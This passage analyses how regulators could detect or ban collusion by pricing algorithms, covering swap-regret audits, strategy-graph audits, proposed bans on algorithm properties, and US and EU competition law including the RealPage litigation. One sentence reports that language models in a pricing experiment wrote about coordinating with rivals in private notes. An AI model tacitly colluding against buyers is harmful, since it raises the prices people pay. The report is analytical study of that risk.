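Another possible measure is policy regret, which compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned under a different fixed policy, accounting for how its rivals would have reacted. Hartline and colleagues reject it because it permits outcomes in which sellers do not best respond in each round. For example, the optimizer in the 2024 equilibrium keeps prices high but has almost no policy regret, because no other algorithm would have earned it much more against the learner.

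### How the audit works

The audit relies on records that the seller keeps while its algorithm is setting real prices, because software can behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. The auditor does not need rivals' prices or the seller's source code, which reveals little about how a neural network will behave.

1. In each round, the seller records the price it charged, the amount it sold, and the probability its algorithm gave to every price on the grid.
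2. The auditor uses these records to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices.
3. The auditor calculates the seller's swap regret for each production cost it might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest figure.
4. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target, r.

The second step works because the seller chooses its prices at random with known probabilities. Suppose it charges 0.40 with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds. It would charge that price about 100 times and might make 60 sales. The auditor counts each of these as 1/0.01 = 100 sales, which gives an estimate of 6,000 sales if the seller had charged 0.40 every time. If the probability changes from round to round, sales count for more in rounds where the price was less likely.

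In the third step, the auditor assumes whichever cost, within an allowed range, makes the seller's regret smallest. This gives the seller the benefit of the doubt, since a price of 0.50 may be far too high for a seller with no costs but right for one with a cost of 0.30.

A seller is then very likely to pass if its true regret is at most r and it has tried every price often enough. It is very likely to fail if its regret is at least 2r at every allowed cost. The error margin is larger when the seller rarely experiments, so a competitive seller can fail because its records contain too little evidence.

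### How much data the audit needs

According to Hartline, the number of rounds needed is of the order of

(k·p / (a·r))² × log(k/δ).

Here k is the number of prices on the grid, p is the highest of them, a is the smallest probability the seller gives to any price in any round, and r is the target regret per round. The symbol δ is the accepted probability of a wrong verdict, not a discount factor.

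For a grid of 20 prices up to 1, with a = 0.01, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 20/0.0005 = 40,000, and its square is 1.6 billion. The logarithm of 400 is about 6, so the result is roughly ten billion rounds, times a constant that the formula omits. With the constants in the theorem that Hartline and colleagues proved in 2025, the number is about 32 billion rounds, which would take about a thousand years for a seller that changed its price every second.

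This many rounds is enough to guarantee the audit's accuracy. A seller needs nearly as many to pass at all, because even one with no regret cannot pass until the error margin falls to 2r, or 0.10. If the seller's least likely price has a probability of 0.01 in every round, that takes about eight billion rounds.

More experimentation would shorten the audit but cost the seller money. A seller can give each of 20 prices a probability of at least 0.01 by picking a price uniformly at random in a fifth of its rounds. In the worst case, this adds 0.20 to its regret, four times the target. Reducing the minimum probability to 0.001 limits the added regret to 0.02, but the audit then requires a hundred times as many rounds.

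A target of 0.05 is also not very strict. On this grid, the highest competitive price is 0.10. If two sellers both charged 0.20, each would earn 0.10 a round, and either could have earned 0.15 by undercutting to 0.15. Each seller's regret is therefore 0.05, so both meet the target while charging twice the highest competitive price.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit requires a large number of rounds and consider it more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales. Whether a better test could work with less data is an open question.

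### Prices the seller never charges

The 2024 audit requires a seller to give every price some probability in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement, because a competitive seller may have good reasons to avoid certain prices. It may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, for instance, or know that a price would be unprofitable.

For a price the seller never tries, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the evidence allows. Demand does not rise with price, so if a seller only ever charges 0.40 and 0.50, it could not have sold more at 0.45 than at 0.40, and the auditor uses the sales at 0.40 for 0.45. For 0.30, which is below every price the seller tried, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret because it is the highest regret consistent with the records. In the formula for the number of rounds, a becomes the smallest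 probability among the prices the seller uses.

They also show that an auditor sometimes doesn't need the recorded probabilities. If an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate how likely it was to charge each price from the prices it charged over a period of time. But nobody has yet designed a test for whether an algorithm changes slowly enough.

The audit evaluates one run of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and the competitive one comes up, the seller passes, even if the auditor has evidence of the coin toss. Hartline and colleagues therefore call their definition consequentialist, because it judges conduct by its outcome rather than its inherent character. They argue that no auditor could judge inherent character from observable data alone, since the data don't show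 what the seller would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

Chassang and Ortner would apply the standard while the algorithm is running. They propose that a firm enclose its pricing software in a second program, called a pricing wrapper. The wrapper records the firm's costs, prices and profits, and the prices the software recommends. It follows the recommendations when they increase current profit and replaces them when the record shows that another price would earn more. If every seller's regret becomes small, the programs cannot use future rewards to keep prices high.

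The wrapper has to experiment too, because it cannot observe how much profit other prices would have produced. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long that would take in a realistic market.

### What happens to the learner and the optimizer

In the equilibrium found by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the learner is competitive by this definition because its swap regret vanishes, but the optimizer is not. In the version with continuous prices, the learner charges just below 1, so the optimizer could have sold in every round at a slightly lower price and earned nearly 1 a round. It earns only 1/e, or about 0.37, so its regret is about 0.63 a round, more than twelve times the target of 0.05. Its ordinary regret is the same, because a single replacement price is best for every price it charges.

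The optimizer could not pass the audit by appearing to have a high cost. Even if the auditor allowed any cost from 0 to 1, the optimizer's regret would be at least 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26. A seller with a cost near 1 would not be best responding if it often sold for 0.40 or 0.50. Hartline and colleagues likewise expect the optimizer to fail their audit.

The learner might still fail the 2025 audit in practice. On the one-cent grid, it settles on 0.98 and earns about 0.36 a round. If it never tried a lower price, the audit would assume that 0.97 would have sold in every round. At its true cost of zero, its pessimistic regret would then be 0.61, the same as the optimizer's regret on that grid. To show that it is competitive, the learner has to keep trying prices that it has already learned are no better.

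The verdicts fit Hartline's view that the optimizer alone is responsible for the high prices. If the optimizer had to switch to an algorithm with vanishing swap regret, prices would fall to the competitive level without any change to the learner's software. The regulator would not have to decide whether the original market was collusive.

### Sellers that get the wrong verdict

Uncertainty about costs is a bigger problem in the logit market, where some customers stay with the more expensive seller. In the earlier example with τ = 10, a strategist charges 0.59 in every round and its rival learns to charge 0.46. The strategist's true cost is zero, which makes its regret about 0.14 a round, so it should fail the test. But 0.59 would be the best response for a seller with a cost of about 0.46. If the auditor considers that cost plausible, the strategist's apparent regret is zero, and it can pass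 the test once it has experimented enough.

Algorithms can reach such prices without anyone misreporting a cost. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning programs without memory in the market with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. After a million rounds, the sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest-profit equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10 but about 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor allowed costs as high as 0.30.

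The regret in this simulation was small even at the true cost, because the supra-competitive prices raised profits only slightly. A test with a target of 0.05 would miss it, and lowering the target to 0.006 would require about seventy times as many rounds. However, the estimates were informative after only a million rounds, which suggests that an auditor willing to give up the formal guarantee could use far less data.

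To reduce errors about costs, Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the market to find out which costs are reasonable. Regulators could also require companies that supply pricing software to log the costs their customers enter.

Some competitive firms would also fail because the test treats competition as maximising profit in the current round, and a firm may have good reasons to look further ahead. Chassang and Ortner give the example of a manufacturer that prices below cost because it becomes more efficient as it produces more. A manufacturer with a long backlog may charge more than the price that maximises its current profit, because further orders would raise its future costs.

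Sellers whose mistakes help buyers also fail the test. In the Bertrand game on the one-cent grid, suppose a seller charges 0.10 while its rival always charges 0.50. The seller makes every sale and earns 0.10 a round, but it could have earned 0.49 by charging 0.49. Its regret is 0.39, so a regulator enforcing the rule would push it to charge nearly five times as much.

Roth objected, as Quanta Magazine reported, that a seller may have regret because it is "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. Hartline and colleagues reply that profit-seeking sellers can easily obtain algorithms that optimise, so using one that doesn't is unlikely to serve a reasonable business purpose. This is a good answer for a large retailer that buys sophisticated software, but it is less convincing for a small shop whose software just keeps the price at 0.59, especially since complying may mean keeping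 records for billions of rounds.

The shop's owner could also set the price by hand, which the rule would not cover. Hartline acknowledged this limit to Quanta Magazine. The optimizer's strategy is just as easy to carry out without software, because it never responds to the learner. A person could draw each day's price from a prepared list, and if the learner's algorithm keeps running for long enough, prices will rise just as they would if software set the optimizer's prices.

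### Looking for punishment in a pricing rule

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, August 2026) presents an audit that looks for reward-punishment schemes instead. It assumes that an auditor can freeze two sellers' pricing programs and find out what each would charge after any pair of previous prices. The auditor draws a point for each pair and an arrow to the pair that would follow. This strategy graph shows how the programs would respond to price cuts that never happened in the market, so the auditor doesn't have to force any.

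From any starting point, the arrows eventually lead to a pair of prices that repeats, or to a cycle. If the programs are competing, most points lead there directly. If they punish price cuts and then forgive them, many points lead first to a pair of low prices and only then back to the high ones. The main sign of collusion is a bottleneck, a single point through which many return paths pass. Another sign is that few points lead directly to the prices that repeat.

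Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, with each program choosing from 15 prices. Both measures had a correlation of about 0.67 in absolute value with the amount by which profits exceeded the competitive level. Among the most collusive pairs of patient programs, the median bottleneck lay on the return paths of 223 of a possible 224 points. The auditor does not need to know demand, costs or the competitive price, so the method is useful where uncertainty about costs would undermine a test of regret.

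The method detects collusion in Harrington's sense only when sellers return to high prices after punishing a price cut. If the punishment is permanent, almost every point leads to the competitive price, and prices stay there. The high price is in a small separate part of the graph, which the measures don't count. In a simplified game with three prices, 28 of the 101 equilibria looked competitive, and 27 of those contained a permanent-punishment scheme. Learned programs rarely punish permanently, but a programmer could easily write one that does.

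The two audits give different results for the main cases.

| Sellers | Swap-regret audit | Strategy-graph audit |
|---|---|---|
| Two that charge 1 and punish cuts briefly | Both should fail, with regret of 0.49 a round | Shows signs of collusion |
| Two that charge 1 and punish cuts forever | Both should fail, with regret of 0.49 a round | Looks competitive |
| A no-swap-regret learner and a static optimizer | Only the optimizer should fail | Does not apply, and there is no punishment to find |
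| Two UCB programs whose experiments coincide | Regret is about 0.05 a round, so the verdict depends on the target | Does not apply while they are learning |
| Two no-swap-regret learners | Both should pass | Does not apply while they are learning |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their method as a way to decide where to investigate, not as proof of collusion. They have no general cutoff for how large a bottleneck must be to count as suspicious. A bottleneck can also come from an operational constraint or from an arbitrary response to prices the program seldom saw in training. The graph can become too large to check. Two sellers with 100 prices and a one-round memory have 10,000 possible situations, and a two-round memory gives them 100 million.

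A regulator could use a strategy graph to follow up a failed regret audit. High regret shows that a seller passed up profitable price changes, but not why. If the seller's program is deterministic and has stopped learning, the graph may show whether the program was avoiding punishment or had failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable.

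## What competition law would and would not reach

A regret audit can show that a seller priced uncompetitively, and a strategy graph can show that it punished price cuts. Neither finding would make the seller liable under cartel law in the United States or the European Union, because that law prohibits agreements between firms, not high prices.

### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US cartel law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Harrington explains that US courts look for a "meeting of minds" and EU courts for a "concurrence of wills". In practice, US courts also want evidence that the firms communicated, though an indirect exchange of assurances can be enough.

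Harrington concludes that collusion, in the economist's sense, is legal. The law prohibits reaching it by agreement, so a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. Two sellers that settle on a grim trigger just by watching each other's prices commit no offence, although this is the textbook case of collusion. Managers who meet and promise each other to charge a price of 1 break the law even if neither mentions a price war.

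A wider economic definition of collusion would therefore not make anyone liable. Even if economists agreed to call the 2024 equilibrium collusion, it would still be lawful when firms reached it independently, as the grim trigger is.

The European position is similar. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) cites a 2017 submission in which the EU told the OECD that Article 101 leaves producers free to take their competitors' foreseeable conduct into account when setting prices. The optimizer sets prices on this basis.

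Judges have left this gap because they lack a workable remedy, not because they approve of the prices. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but that it is "close to impossible" to devise a remedy a court could enforce. He asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets its prices. Hartline's swap-regret standard comes close to such an order, because a seller meets it by pricing well against what its rivals actually charged, regardless of how they might have reacted to a different price. It answers Breyer's objection only if an auditor could collect enough data to enforce it.

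### Software without a meeting of minds

Cartel law applies to pricing software when people have agreed on how to use it. In 2015, the US Department of Justice charged a former e-commerce executive over a scheme in which rival sellers agreed to fix the prices of posters on Amazon and used algorithms to carry out the agreement.

Harrington considers the harder case of managers who independently adopt learning programs and do not foresee that the programs will collude. He sees two obstacles to liability. The programs observe only ordinary market data, such as past prices and sales, so nobody has communicated. And the managers have no mutual understanding, because none of them expected high prices to result.

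A company is responsible for what its employees agree to, but Harrington doubts that a court could also hold it responsible for what its software "agreed" to. He cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program can manipulate symbols by following rules without understanding them, in which case two programs cannot have a mutual understanding. Searle has many critics, but even a program that understood its market could not reach an agreement unless it also grasped that its rival was charging a high price on the understanding that both would do so.

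Some lawyers argue that software is always the product of its programmers, who could have made it comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that compliance only means not communicating in ways that would be illegal for managers, so a program that coordinates through its prices alone already complies.

The question of understanding is less hypothetical for language models, since some in Lee's experiment wrote about coordination in their notes. Chen cites a 2023 article arguing that such models can have the criminal intent to collude. But in Lee's markets each model's notes were private, so a court looking for communication between the sellers would still have found only prices.

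### Harrington's proposed ban

Courts prohibit communication partly because they can't observe a manager's pricing strategy. If one petrol station raises its price and another follows, the second may be accepting an invitation to collude, or both may be paying more for fuel. Software's pricing strategy can, in principle, be inspected, so Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms whether or not anyone has agreed to use them.

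In one example, two sellers each choose between a low and a high price. High prices can last only if the sellers' programs react to each other's past prices, such as by charging the low price for one round after either seller undercuts. A law could prohibit programs in this market from using the rival's past prices and still leave sellers free to charge whatever they liked.

Harrington does not recommend that rule for real markets, where a seller may need its rivals' prices to estimate demand. The list of banned properties would have to cover collusive programs but not competitive ones. He measures this by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a collusive program has a banned property divided by the probability that a competitive program does.

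Suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs are collusive. One list catches 40 of them and 19 of the 950 competitive programs, so its likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 2%, or 40. A ban on every reaction to rivals' prices might catch all 50 collusive programs but also 760 competitive ones, for a ratio of only 1.25. The highest ratio is not always best, because a very short list could spare every competitive program and still miss most of the collusion.

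Harrington is hopeful that a good list of properties to ban exists. Firms gain from pricing software because it estimates demand, finds the best price, reacts quickly to market conditions and tailors prices to customers. None of this requires a firm to influence what its rivals will charge later. To find the list, he proposes running learning programs in simulated markets, looking for properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive, then repeating the simulations with those properties banned.

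An authority could check a program in two ways. In static testing, it reads the code. This can work for Q-learning, because the table of estimates shows which price the program would choose in each situation, but it is of little use for a neural network. In dynamic testing, the authority feeds the program different market conditions and records its prices. To look for retaliation, it can hold costs and demand fixed and vary only the rivals' prices. But there may be too many conditions to try, and a program that is still learning may no longer behave as it did when it aroused suspicion.

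Firms could run the same tests on their own software, so they would know in advance whether they were complying. Harrington thinks the ban would fit badly under Section 1, since the ban would apply even without an agreement, but could come under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". In cartel matters, the Commission has mostly used Section 5 against firms that invited a rival to collude when there was no evidence that the rival accepted.

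### Whether the ban would catch the learner or the optimizer

Static testing would find no retaliation rule in either seller's code.

Dynamic testing would clear the optimizer immediately, since it never responds to its rival.

The learner's result depends on how long the test lasts. In the earlier example, the learner kept charging 0.98 until its rival had undercut it for about 5,200 rounds. If the authority simulated a rival that charged 0.97 for 1,000 rounds, the learner would still charge 0.98 almost every time. After 10,000 rounds, it would nearly always charge less than 0.97. The longer test would show that the learner cuts its price when its rival does, but an ordinary competitor does that too. A learner that records only its own profits would not respond if the authority changed the rival's prices and left the profit data alone.

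If the authority looked only for costly retaliation, the learner would pass, apart from a vanishing share of rounds.

A broader passage in Harrington's article suggests a different conclusion. He writes that a program is collusive only if its price depends on rivals responding in a particular way. One of his examples is a seller that keeps its price up because a cut would start a price war. The optimizer, which avoids cutting its price because the learner would cut too, is close to this example.

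| Banned property | Grim trigger | Learner | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retaliation rule in the code | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Lower prices after a rival's cut | Caught | Caught, if the test is long enough | Not caught |
| Retaliation that costs the punisher | Caught | Not caught, apart from rare rounds | Not caught |
| High prices that depend on how rivals would respond | Caught | Not caught | Caught in principle |

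The last property is hard to test because the dependence lies in how somebody chose the optimizer's distribution, not in the pricing rule. If a learning program found the distribution, an authority could retrain that program against a rival that always charges 0.98. If the program then moved to 0.97, the authority could conclude that only the learner's reaction had kept it from undercutting. If a programmer entered the distribution by hand, there would be nothing to retrain, and the authority would have to rely on documents or testimony.

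A list based on retaliation would either miss both sellers or cover the wrong one. A list based on anticipating rivals' reactions would cover the seller that Hartline holds responsible, but also the slower seller in Brown and MacKay's model. Courts would then face Breyer's question again, which is how to order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

### Regulation without collusion

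In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, the economist Alexander MacKay and the law professor Samuel Weinstein take a different approach, also based on Brown and MacKay's model. They argue that antitrust law cannot solve a problem that doesn't involve collusion, which they understand as an arrangement in which each firm gives up short-run profit to earn more later. In the markets they describe, no firm makes that sacrifice, so the firms have nothing to agree on.

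On the same day in 2022, three large retailers sold the same packet of allergy medicine for $17, $14 and $13. A shopper who buys the cheapest will think that competition is working. But if the retailers reprice at different speeds, all three prices may be above the competitive level. Investigators who look for matching prices or price wars would find neither.

MacKay and Weinstein therefore propose regulating when and how firms set prices. They consider two kinds of rule, one limiting how often a firm may change its price and the other prohibiting algorithms from relying on rivals' prices. Both would regulate conduct, so a regulator would not need to prove an agreement or calculate the competitive price.

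The rules would work in the model they come from. In the earlier example, the slower seller charged 0.46 and its faster rival charged 0.42. If both had to set prices at the same time and neither could react to the other, both would charge the competitive price of 0.40.

A ban on using rivals' prices would leave the 2024 equilibrium intact, because the optimizer never responds to the learner's prices and the learner can react to the optimizer's prices by observing its own profits.

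A limit on how often firms can change prices would do more, but only by slowing learning. At one price change a day, an exponential-weights learner would take about 1,100 years to complete the 400,000 rounds it needed in the earlier calculation. The limit would also slow a learner that was moving toward a competitive price.

Chen's student note in the *New York University Law Review* moves further away from the collusion framework. She argues that lawyers have treated pricing software too much like a human conspirator, and that some of the harm it does looks little like collusion. She wants regulators to look instead at how a system is built, especially the firm's long-term commitment to a strategy, the data the system uses, and whether firms get the system from a third party. Her remedies include restrictions on data and rules about design and transparency, alongside antitrust law.

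Regulating commitment is attractive in the 2024 case because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider commitment the source of the high prices, and a regulator could address it without deciding whether the learner's adaptation is a threat. But commitment is too common to be suspicious in itself. A shop that prints its prices in an annual catalogue is more firmly committed to them than the optimizer is to its own. A regulator would still need a standard for telling harmful commitments from harmless ones, and the candidates, such as regret, retaliation and the level of prices, are already in dispute.

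### Recent American laws and the RealPage case

American legislators and prosecutors have focused on Chen's third feature, software that one supplier provides to several competitors. The best-known supplier is RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords. According to Chen, the Department of Justice and eight state attorneys general sued RealPage and several large landlords, alleging that the program helped the landlords coordinate and raise rents. The department agreed to settle its claims against RealPage in November 2025 and filed a proposed final judgment.

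The case was about coordination through shared software. Because the department settled, the court did not have to decide whether landlords who follow the same program's recommendations have made an agreement. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee let the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia continue seeking fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords. The judge barred their claims on behalf of residents because private settlements had already covered them.

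California's AB 325 amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, with effect from January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* creates two prohibitions:

- Nobody may use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.
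- Nobody may use or distribute one while coercing another person to adopt the price it recommends.

The prohibition on conspiracies in California's AB 325 requires an agreement as well as shared software, so it adds little to what was already illegal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, describes it as clarifying that the Cartwright Act covers price-fixing through shared software. The bill's coercion rule does not mention an agreement, but it requires pressure on someone to follow a recommendation. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), an earlier draft would have prohibited algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, but legislators dropped that rule.

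The procedural change in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16756.1* may have the widest reach, because it applies to every conspiracy claim under the Act, with or without software. A plaintiff only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This could help a plaintiff who has noticed high prices get past the first stage of a lawsuit and obtain the sellers' documents. The plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement, which independent owners of a learner and an optimizer never made.

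California's focus on shared software fits the theory poorly, because the 2024 equilibrium requires two different algorithms, while two sellers that share a no-swap-regret algorithm end up at competitive prices. It better fits the UCB programs, which kept prices high only when every seller used the same version. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law does not affect businesses that use their own proprietary tools.

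New York's law covers only residential rents but goes further. It took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software with a "coordinating function", which means that it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners or managers, processes them, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The act treats a landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on these recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement.

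The law keeps the word "agreement" but removes the need to prove that landlords communicated. In substance, it depends on shared data and the use of a recommendation, not on the level of rents or the presence of a threat. If the learner and the optimizer were landlords, the optimizer, which was not pricing competitively, would fall outside the definition because it does not need to collect anyone's rents. The learner was pricing competitively but might be covered if it gathered its rival's rents, depending on how a court read "collecting" data from owners.

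For now, the state cannot enforce the provision against landlords. RealPage challenged it, and on 29 September 2026 federal judge Valerie Caproni issued a preliminary injunction. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, the court held that rent recommendations are commercial speech even when software generates them, and that the provision probably restricts them more than the First Amendment allows. The court described its decision as a "close call". New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage has urged it to stand by the ruling, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

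Devlin thinks laws that restrict pricing recommendations are the most exposed to challenge, whether they regulate the supplier or the business that follows the advice. A ban like Harrington's might face the same challenge when a firm buys its software from a vendor that recommends prices. A rule limiting how often a firm may change its actual prices looks safer, because it doesn't restrict recommendations.

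### Dominance in EU law

Article 102 of the EU treaty can apply even without an agreement between firms. It prohibits one or more firms from abusing a dominant position, and charging unfair selling prices can be an abuse. The United States has no general prohibition on unfair prices, although Harrington notes that some states have laws against price gouging.

Two firms can hold a dominant position together, but EU courts have made threats part of the test for joint dominance. In *Airtours*, a 2002 merger case, the court held that tacit coordination requires a market transparent enough for firms to monitor one another, a deterrent against departing from the common policy, and no outside competitors or customers who could undermine that policy. In *Laurent Piau* (2005), it applied the same conditions to abuse of dominance.

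It is unclear whether the learner and the optimizer would meet this test. The learner's adaptation deters the optimizer from undercutting, so a court that accepted any effective deterrent might find the condition met. But nothing the optimizer does deters the learner, and it is doubtful that the two have a common policy when one of them is simply charging its most profitable price.
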